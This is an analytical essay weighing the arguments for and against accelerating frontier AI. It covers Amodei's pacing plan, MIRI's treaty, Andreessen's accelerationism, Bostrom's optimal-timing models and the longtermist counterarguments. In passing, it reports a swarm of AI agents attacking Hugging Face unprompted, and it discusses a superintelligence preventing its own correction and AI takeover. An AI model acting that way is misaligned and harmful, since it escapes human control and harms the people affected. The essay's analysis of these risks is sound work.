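# How the arguments for and against accelerating AI development weigh against each other

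## The arguments, and what it means for one to outweigh the rest

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which people in the field call the frontier. Governments can speed these companies up with money, chips and light rules, or slow them down with tests, limits and treaties. People who favour speed point to the medicine and wealth that AI could bring, and to the danger of a rival building more powerful systems first. Those who would rather delay fear that developers will lose control of what they build, or that someone will use it to harm the public.

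Few people on either side deny that the other side's concerns matter. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he also asked the whole industry to slow down. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much weight each consideration should get relative to the others.

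### A range of speeds

"Faster or slower" covers at least five policies. Acceleration is any choice that makes more capable AI arrive earlier than it otherwise would. Carrying on lets companies and their investors set the speed, which is already high. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) describes the present state as "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Pacing slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A pause temporarily stops the training or deployment of more capable systems. A ban forbids such systems until some condition is met, which may take decades.

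The words "pause" and "ban" leave out much of the detail. Under the proposal in *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett), developers would pause only when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a ban that would leave existing AI in use. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, the usual measure of the computing that goes into a model, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. This limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many operations.

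People also want to change what kind of AI work is done, not only how fast it moves. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) uses "slowing down" to mean a general loss of speed, a shift of effort from riskier work to safer work, or a halt to particular kinds of system until their makers can show that they are safe. Someone could favour the shift of effort and still want plenty of AI research. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, similarly argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit will not by itself lead to the right direction.

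When Grace was writing, in her experience, people who feared extinction from AI mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it. She collected their reasons, all of which people still give: slowing down would mean losing an arms race, nobody could coordinate the whole world, delay would only postpone extinction by a few years, and fast progress might even be safer.

### The considerations and which way they push

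The case for accelerating AI begins with people who are ill now. If a more capable system would find a cure, then during each month of delay people die whom the cure would have saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. This argument weakens only to the extent that existing AI can provide the same benefits.

Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, is mostly a reason to delay. An automated training process, rather than an engineer, sets the hundreds of billions of internal numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with certainty how the resulting model would act in situations unlike its training. Developers can correct a chatbot with faulty goals, but a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, might be able to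 prevent the correction, in which case they would not get a second attempt.

One part of the misalignment argument favours speed, though. Safety researchers may need very capable models to study, and may want to use them to help with the research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists this among the arguments for racing, since if safety research depends on frontier models, slowing their development slows the research too.

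Both sides appeal to competition. Those who favor speed argue that AGI (artificial general intelligence, which matches people at nearly all cognitive work) could give the country that owns it a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of a lead to dominate all others. President Trump's version is that whoever wins AI, wins, which Leavy (2026) endorsed in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. But the same rivalry is also a reason to want every country to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racers give up safety for speed, and that a state which expects to lose the race might start a war to prevent the loss. Companies face commercial pressure to make the same trade, which Amodei calls a race to the bottom. A proposal to slow down can also look like a competitive move. China called the American pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are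 US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

Access control means deciding who may use a powerful model, on what terms, and whether anyone can download its weights, the trained numbers that make it work. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier systems could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure, and that biological risks might follow. These risks are an argument for testing models before release and restricting who can use the strongest ones. Leavy argues against American restrictions because they would leave the developing world to build on Chinese AI. He reports that users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model with open weights, three billion times in six months. People who want the United States to race often support controls too, as long as they apply to China.

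Concentration of power is harder to assign to one side, because both a race and a slowdown could cause it. A company or government with sole control of AGI could use it to dominate others even if the system did exactly what its owner intended, which is a reason to fear one developer getting there quickly. But a slowdown would also give power to whoever administers it. Karpf objects to giving Amodei that role, since Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and, in Karpf's view, is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Scher and colleagues concede that even their treaty would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think it would open fewer than the present course.

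### Where the main positions stand

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published the best-known statement of accelerationism in October 2023. It defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", as quoted in Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). Andreessen holds that technology and free markets have raised living standards for centuries and will keep doing so if nobody obstructs them. He wrote that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," as quoted by Jones (2023) in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, and he called preventable deaths of this kind "a form of murder". Axios noted that early investors in AI, including Andreessen, stand to gain most from it. Karpf makes the same complaint about Amodei, so a reader who discounts one for self-interest should discount the other. Not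 all accelerationists oppose pacing. Venkatesh Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

Some people want to race to AGI to stay ahead of China. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote in 2024 that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose this view, say it rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or will race. Those who favor racing need a lead, measured in the months a rival would take to reach the front-runner's present level. Slowing China would extend a US lead just as well as speeding up the United States, so this position has less in common with Andreessen's than it seems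 to.

Amodei's September 2026 essay is the main statement of the case for pacing. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and had advanced drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without anyone asking them to. Under his three-step plan, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and has since announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*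 (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement.

Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 "made little sense", because researchers could learn little from that year's models about aligning dangerous ones. They can learn a lot from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce risk. People who favor racing also argue that safety research needs capable systems, but Amodei uses this premise to support a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can build it safely.

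Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that last point. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty based on this conclusion, in which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. They acknowledge that a halt would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets, but they think racing is worse. They add that people who don't fear misalignment might support a halt for other reasons, such as the risk of mass unemployment.

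Some plans fall between pacing and a ban and depend on what others do. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) says he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard for a deal with China. If China refused and raced anyway, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing the race. Lifland and Amodei agree about China's importance but differ on how long it would take to make the risk very small. Lifland says it would take many years, longer than any American lead, while Amodei, as Lifland reads him, thinks a domestic slowdown might be enough.

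### Three meanings of weight

The usual way to compare choices with uncertain results is by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. A bet with a 90% chance of winning 10 and a 10% chance of losing 50 has an expected value of 9 minus 5, or 4.

Calculating a risk that builds up over time requires a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A catastrophe here means something irreversible, such as extinction or permanent loss of human control. At a constant hazard of 1% a month, the chance of getting through a year is 0.99^12, or 88.6%, so the year's risk is 11.4%. Halving the monthly hazard to 0.5% lowers the year's risk to 5.8%.

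Suppose that the only way to cut the risk of catastrophe by half, or about 5.5 percentage points, is to give up one year of AI's benefits. In expected value, the delay is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than about 18 times as bad as losing that year of benefits. These figures are invented, but in real disputes people can likewise disagree about how large the risk is, how far delay reduces it, or how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the wait.

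The "weight" of a consideration can mean how much it adds to the expected value of a choice, how often it changes the choice across the range of assumptions that reasonable people hold, or how far it moves people's beliefs when they hear it. The table shows how these measures can give different results, using invented points in favour of slowing down across ten equally plausible cases. Everything else adds 2 points in every case.

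| Consideration | Points for slowing down | Average | Cases where leaving it out changes the choice | Shift in listeners' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | +100 in one case, 0 in nine | +10 | 1 of 10 | 2% |
| Competition | −3 in every case | −3 | 9 of 10 | 6% |

Misalignment is the heavier consideration by expected value, but competition is heavier by the other two measures. In nine cases the total is −1, so speed wins, though it would not win without competition. In the remaining case the total is +99. The last column could as easily favor misalignment, since it depends on what listeners had already heard.

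Which measure matters depends on what the ten cases represent. If they are possible states of the world and nobody can tell which is real, a government has to make one choice for all of them. The average total is +9, so it should slow down, and misalignment is the reason. If each case is instead the view of a different analyst who is sure of its assumptions, nine of the ten analysts will vote for speed. People could honestly report either result and seem to contradict each other.

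### Dominance

A consideration dominates if it settles the decision whatever plausible values the other considerations take. In the table's terms, misalignment would dominate if its points kept the total above zero even when every other consideration took its worst plausible value. It meets this condition only in the one case where it is worth 100 points, not in the nine where it is worth nothing. Competition doesn't dominate either, because a large enough risk of misalignment outweighs it.

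Game theorists use "dominant" in a different sense, for a strategy that is the best choice whatever the other player does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the racers' view as a game between two countries. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing is then the dominant strategy, though both countries would do better by holding back. But if the danger of misaligned AI cuts the lone racer's 4 to below 3, a country whose rival holds back does better to hold back too, so racing is no longer dominant. Proving that racing is dominant in a game that leaves out misalignment therefore cannot establish that competition dominates misalignment.

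Two of the positions above come close to claiming dominance. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder would, if true, make slowing it very hard to justify. Scher and colleagues write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", which would settle the matter even for people who think extinction unlikely. A critic can refute either claim by finding one plausible set of values that reverses the decision, and can use numerical tests to search for one. Andreessen's claim is vulnerable to any sizeable chance that faster AI kills more people than it saves. The 10% argument is harder to refute, but it still assumes that a halt would remove most of the risk and would not cause a comparable disaster. Amodei objects that the probability isn't fixed, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build the systems.

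Grace described how people falsely conclude that one argument outweighs the rest by treating any force greater than zero as if it were infinite. They count a slowdown as no time at all if it cannot last forever, and they call a rule worthless if it would miss one dangerous project. Her remedy was to remember that real quantities are finite. In one of her examples, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace offered the case as evidence that societies can hold back a valuable technology for decades, but it is also evidence for Andreessen's point that holding one back can cause deaths.

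## Models of the best time to launch

Several researchers have tried to calculate the best date to launch superintelligence. They imagine a single decision-maker who controls the timing and must weigh the people who will die during the wait against the chance that the launch kills everyone. Nobody has that control, but the simplification lets researchers work out how the benefits of earlier AI trade off against the risk of misalignment before they account for competition or access control.

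In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the most detailed of these models. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who exist now, which many of his readers objected to on moral grounds. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette goes on living, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day. He thinks humanity is more like a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who will also die without it, only later.

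### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching at once and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, and someone who faced it indefinitely would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

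(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%.

This figure is a threshold, not an estimate of the risk, and it ignores the option of waiting for a safer system. It also depends on an average over very different outcomes. If there is a 97% chance that nobody survives, the 3% chance of living 1,400 years still contributes 42 years to the average. Bostrom headed his table of such thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk", but when readers objected in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he replied that it could be highly misleading to say the model shows that a 97% risk is acceptable.

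The threshold also depends on a huge gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%.

### When waiting makes the launch safer

Waiting can be worthwhile if safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Suppose people die at a constant annual rate m₀ before the launch and at a lower rate m₁ after a successful one. A constant death rate of m leaves people with 1/m years to live on average. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ at 1/1,400, which give average remaining lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years. Suppose also that the risk p of a fatal launch shrinks at a continuous rate k, from p₀ initially to p₀e<sup>−kt</sup> after t years.

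Now take someone who is alive today and consider a short delay of d years. The person lives through the delay, which adds d years of life. The delay also lowers the launch risk by kpd, and since surviving the launch is worth 1/m₁ years, that adds kpd/m₁. Against this, the person has a chance m₀d of dying before the launch, which would have been worth (1 − p)/m₁ years. Dividing everything by d, the gains and the loss are equal when

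1 + kp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁.

Multiplying through by m₁ and collecting the terms in p gives the launch rule. The best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k),

and if the risk is already below p*, the best moment is now.

These examples assume a starting risk of 50%. If safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.010 and p* is 0.0243/0.0351, or 69%. The risk is already lower than that, so the planner should launch at once. If safety work removes 10% a year, k is 0.105 and p* is 18.6%, which the risk reaches after 9.4 years. If it removes 50% a year, k is 0.693 and p* is 3.4%, which the risk reaches after 3.9 years.

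The table gives Bostrom's results for a wider range of values.

| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

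*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader who recoded the model reported the misprint in the comments on the paper, and the formula gives 31.4.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. When progress is slow, a year of waiting removes little risk, while 2.5% of the people alive die of other causes. When progress is fast, waiting for a much safer system is worthwhile but doesn't take long. The best wait is longest at rates in between. With a starting risk of 50%, it peaks at about 9.6 years, when safety work removes a little under 8% of the risk each year. Below about 2.3% a year, there is no reason to wait.

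If k is zero, the rule becomes 1 − m₁/m₀, which gives the same 97% as the choice between launching now and never launching. A planner following the rule would therefore accept a 97% risk only if waiting achieved nothing. At 10% progress a year, the planner would accept at most 18.6%.

The formula makes the best launch date look more precise than it is, because life expectancy changes slowly around that date. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait is eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The reader who found the misprint calculated that people willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years. The two waits differ much more in who dies and how. By Bostrom's formula, waiting 11 years instead of eight months would cut the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%, but about 24% of the people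 alive today would die before the launch, rather than 2%.

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then changes what the planner values. The next table shows how this affects the best waiting time when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year.

| What the planner values | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all counted equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
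| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Discounting, and life ten times as good after launch | now | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
| Discounting, life twice as good, and risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting here means caring less about a year of life simply because it comes later. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of future life are worth only about 33 years today, while the 40 years people already expect are worth 18. The 1,400 years are therefore worth less than twice as much as the 40, rather than 35 times as much. By the same reasoning as before, the 97% threshold falls to 44%.

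A 3% discount rate can delay the best time to launch by decades if safety research goes badly. At 1% progress a year and a starting risk of 50%, it turns an immediate launch into a wait of 29 years, and at higher starting risks the wait reaches 76 years or more. With no safety progress, the planner should never launch at a risk of 50%. Bostrom's claim that discounting "rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high" holds when safety research goes well. At 10% progress a year, the same 3% rate adds about two years to the wait.

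The better life would be after launch, the earlier the best launch date, but only up to a point. People have to survive the launch to enjoy that life, so waiting is still worthwhile while safety is improving quickly. With a 3% discount rate, safety progress of 10% a year and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is about 3.6 years even if life after launch would be infinitely good.

Quality of life can also reverse the effect of discounting. If life after launch is only longer, a planner with a higher discount rate waits longer, because the extra centuries count for less. The same planner launches sooner if life also becomes much better, because the improvement is worth more the earlier it comes. When life after launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

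Risk aversion, by contrast, favors a later launch. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, which suggests that they value each additional year less than the one before. Bostrom represents this with a utility function in which the value of x years is proportional to x<sup>0.74</sup>, an exponent in the middle of the range that health economists have estimated. Someone with these preferences would accept the coin flip only if winning multiplied their remaining years by at least about 2.6. This mild risk aversion lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the risk at launch is still about 21%.

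In the timing model, replacing the figure of 1,400 years with a million shortens the undiscounted wait from a 50% risk only slightly, from 9.4 years to 9.1. One reader had complained that the figure was arbitrary and that a million years would have meant launching immediately in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", but the reader was wrong about the effect on this model. A much smaller figure changes the result more. If superintelligence would add just 20 years of life, the wait grows to 19.5 years.

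The death rate before the launch matters more, and it differs from person to person. By the same rule, again with a 50% risk and 10% progress, someone with ten years to live should want the launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier date, and that a government that prioritizes the worst off should also choose one.

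He considers one view that would instead favor the young, that life beyond about 70 adds little because the person has already had a full life. He replies that people think this because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Many old people reject this view even under present conditions. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

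### Fast to AGI, then a pause

In the models so far, the planner can launch at any time and safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom next separates the time before anyone can build AGI from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. They would solve the easier problems first, so progress would later slow.

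In his scenarios, safety work reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year thereafter. A pause therefore removes almost half the risk in its first 16 months. At the 5% rate, it removes less than a quarter of what remains over the following five years.

With this schedule, short pauses are usually best. Suppose AGI is five years away and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year until then. If today's risk is 1%, there is no reason to pause. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and three years if it is 80%.

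If the planner can also speed up the arrival of AGI, it is often best to do so, advice that Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is ten years away, today's risk is 50%, and safety work removes only 5% of the risk each year until then. The best plan is to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. The planner gives up ten years of slow safety progress but still gets the fast progress that follows AGI.

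Under the assumed schedule, the accelerated launch carries a risk of about 26%. Waiting the ten years and then pausing for the same 1.3 years would lower the risk to about 16%. The planner accepts the extra ten percentage points because about 22% of the people alive now would otherwise die during those ten years.

The length of the pause also depends mostly on the schedule of safety progress Bostrom assumed. Of the 44 pauses in his main table of scenarios, 32 last exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which he had safety progress slow down. He gives reasons to expect a burst of progress after AGI but no measurements of how large it would be. If researchers could learn just as quickly from earlier systems, there would be less reason to hurry toward AGI. Amodei argues for pacing on the grounds that researchers can already learn a lot from today's models about aligning dangerous ones,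 which implies that the period of rapid safety progress has begun.

A planner who doesn't know how dangerous a system is can also test it. Bostrom supposes that the risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the planner runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner then updates the probabilities of the seven starting values and decides whether to launch or keep working. Passing one test raises the probability that the system began in the safest category from 14% to 24% and lowers the probability that it began in the most dangerous one from 14% to 5%. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

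Testing raises expected utility in all eight scenarios, by 0.06% to 3.6%, but it can make the planner more or less cautious. In one scenario with AGI five years away, it lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, where AGI is available immediately, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the planner no longer holds back systems that keep passing. A test is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

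The best pause also depends on what else happens once AGI is close. In the scenario with AGI five years away, 10% annual progress before it and a starting risk of 80%, the best pause was three years. If weaker AI systems made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause would shrink to 1.3 years. If medicine without AGI brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would grow to 6.3 years, because people would lose less by waiting.

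### Two models with other stakes

A simpler model by Binder (2021) considers only whether humanity survives to launch superintelligence safely. As Bostrom summarizes it, the planner compares a background risk that accumulates over time with a one-off risk from the launch. The best moment comes when the chance of a successful launch is growing, in proportional terms, at the same rate as the background hazard. If h is the annual chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, and launch risk again falls at rate k, the planner should launch when the risk reaches

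p* = h/(h + k).

This is Bostrom's rule with m₁ set to zero and h in place of m₀. The results are very different because a person is far more likely to die in a given year than a species is to go extinct. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, chosen for illustration, and 10% safety progress, the launch risk must fall below 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 38 years instead of 9.4.

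In both of these models, the danger from AI is a step hazard, which comes with an advance in capability, here the launch itself. The economist Charles Jones instead treats it as a state hazard, which accrues for as long as a system exists, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). According to Bostrom's summary, Jones has a planner choose how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The best number of years depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

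In a simple example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, and is the only source of growth. Another year of AI is worthwhile if people value a 10% increase in consumption more than 1% of everything that makes life worth living. The planner should therefore stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, with consumption valued at the margin. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at the start.

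If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, each year of growth adds 0.1 to that multiple, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a total extinction risk of 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that doubling consumption halves the benefit of a further 10% increase, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. The two cases have the same growth rate and annual extinction risk, and differ only in the curvature of utility.

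Curvature matters much less in Bostrom's model because he uses a mild version and applies it to years of life rather than to consumption. People who are already rich may gain little from more goods, but they still want to live longer. Jones's planner likewise tolerates far more risk if AI also lowers death rates. The argument for speed is therefore weaker when it rests on economic growth than when it rests on longer lives, unless people keep valuing extra wealth almost as much as they get richer.

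### Which input matters most, and what is missing

The best time to launch depends most on how the harm from waiting is measured. In Bostrom's basic case, with a 50% starting risk and 10% annual safety progress, the wait is 9.4 years. Raising the discount rate to 5% makes it 12.5 years. A starting risk of 20% shortens it to eight months, while 80% lengthens it to 13.8 years. Cutting safety progress to 1% a year removes the wait altogether. Replacing individual deaths with a 0.1% annual chance of extinction makes it 38 years. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research is going could therefore still disagree by decades, if one counts every death during the wait and the other counts only the end of humanity.

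In these models, neither the benefits of speed nor the risk of misalignment always outweighs the other. When safety progress is slow, a modest change in the discount rate is enough to move the best launch date from now to decades later.

The models leave out rivals, who could make a long wait impossible. Bostrom notes that nobody has full control over the date, and that a badly designed pause could push development into secret projects or less cooperative countries. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the front-runner uses its own lead to pause, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says that lead is only a few months. Many of the pauses in his scenarios last 1.3 years or more, so a single company could not complete them without help from its competitors or a government.

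The models also mostly leave out misuse. In the main ones, every launch either succeeds for everyone or kills everyone, so a few people can never use an obedient superintelligence to dominate the rest or keep the longer lives for themselves. Several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought such outcomes likely, and some considered them worse than death. Including them would lower the value of a technically successful launch. This could justify a longer wait if the extra time made misuse less likely, but safety research on the system alone might not do that.

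Bostrom also leaves future generations out of his calculation, though extinction would prevent all of them from living. He had planned to calculate the best date from their point of view too, but left that for future work "which might never get done".

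## Whose interests count: people alive now or all future people

Counting future generations can reverse the conclusion about whether to accelerate AI, even if estimates of its risks and benefits stay the same. Suppose that delaying AI by ten years would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and that faster AI would have saved everyone who dies in the meantime. At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during the delay. If only people alive now count, the lower extinction risk would save an average of 80 million of the 8 billion, far fewer than the delay would lose.

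Someone who takes the person-affecting view behind Bostrom's timing models should refuse this delay. An impersonal view counts all possible future lives, including those that our choices bring about, so someone who holds it should accept the delay even if it reduced the risk far less.

### The astronomical waste argument

Bostrom made the best-known case for counting future people in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins as an argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support 10<sup>10</sup> people, the supercluster would have room for 10<sup>23</sup>. With lives of about a century, each century of delay in settling it would mean 10<sup>23</sup> fewer lives, or more than 10<sup>13</sup> fewer for every second of delay. If computers can run human minds, the loss is greater. A computer built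 around a star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and a brain needs about 10<sup>17</sup>, so the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second.

On these numbers, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. But extinction would destroy far more value than delay, because galaxies last for billions of years and any realistic delay would last years or decades. If a civilization would otherwise flourish at a constant size for a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total value, and one percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth on average. Removing that one point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom puts it at "over 10 million years", and concludes that the overriding goal for utilitarians should be to reduce existential risk, by which he means the risk of extinction or of a permanent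 and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

People who aren't utilitarians can accept the argument too. They only have to agree that a good life doesn't count for less because many other people have good lives, and counts for little or no less because it comes later. The condition about time is strict, because at the 3% annual discount rate Bostrom used in some of his timing models, removing one percentage point of risk justifies a delay of only about four months.

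*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that humanity's future in space, which some accelerationists cite as a reason to hurry, is a reason for caution. Each year of delay might put one more galaxy out of reach, but extinction could put all of them out of reach. The paper recommends developing AI slowly until existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% a century.

The impersonal view doesn't always favor delay, however. Superintelligence could reduce other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, and delaying it would leave people exposed to them for longer. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to lower total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to other risks. If other dangers carried an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about one percentage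 point to offset the added risk, so the delay in the opening example would not reduce total risk.

Bostrom also considered person-affecting views in 2003. If nobody alive today will live to see people settle the galaxies, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a loss he compared in scale to world poverty or disease. But if there is even a 1% chance that some of them will, they have an enormous amount to gain by living long enough to see it, which is a reason for speed. In his 2026 models, he works out the resulting balance between dying of old age and dying in a catastrophe.

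Some person-affecting views also count people who will exist whatever we choose, but even these give little weight to the next few generations. Almost any large policy affects when people conceive, and so which children they have. Someone born in 2080 after a slowdown would probably not have existed without it, so the slowdown can't have made that person better or worse off.

### If AI replaced humanity

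In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett, who supports accelerating AI, replied to Bostrom's argument. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. Many of them are longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future.

Barnett's main objection is that AI differs from an asteroid. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a dead planet, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist, and could go on to build a civilization and settle the galaxies. That would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive, but AI systems might still live the astronomical number of future lives.

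This helps only if those lives would be worth something. Bostrom has described a world of advanced machines without consciousness as "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks people who expect such a world are assuming, without justification, that only biological brains can produce moral value. Research on AI welfare makes his hope reasonable but doesn't show that it's correct. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues only that AI systems have a realistic chance of mattering morally in the near future, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) warns that the uncertainty may never go away.

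Even if AI systems are conscious, the objection works only if their civilization would be almost exactly as valuable as ours, as David Denkenberger pointed out in the comments on Barnett's post. If it were 99% as valuable, removing one percentage point of takeover risk would still be worth about 100,000 years of delay. Even a large population of AI systems might fall well short of 99%. One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggested that the kinds of beings that exist could matter much more than how many there are. An AI civilization could also turn out better than a human one, and if the two had the same expected value, the astronomical stakes would cancel. But claiming that they have the same expected value is much stronger than claiming that AI systems could be conscious.

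Barnett's objection also doesn't cover catastrophes that AI wouldn't survive. Toby Tremlett, another commenter, gave the example of a biological weapon that kills everyone before AI can manage without people. The power plants would fail, and the AI would stop running. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million. By Bostrom's arithmetic, removing even that risk would justify a century's delay.

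### How long the effects of delay last

Barnett replied to Denkenberger that preventing an AI takeover now would probably only delay the loss of human control. The benefit would then be some extra years of human rule on Earth, which is very little by astronomical standards. Denkenberger agreed that people would probably lose control eventually, but argued that the stakes are still astronomical if there is even a tiny chance of keeping control.

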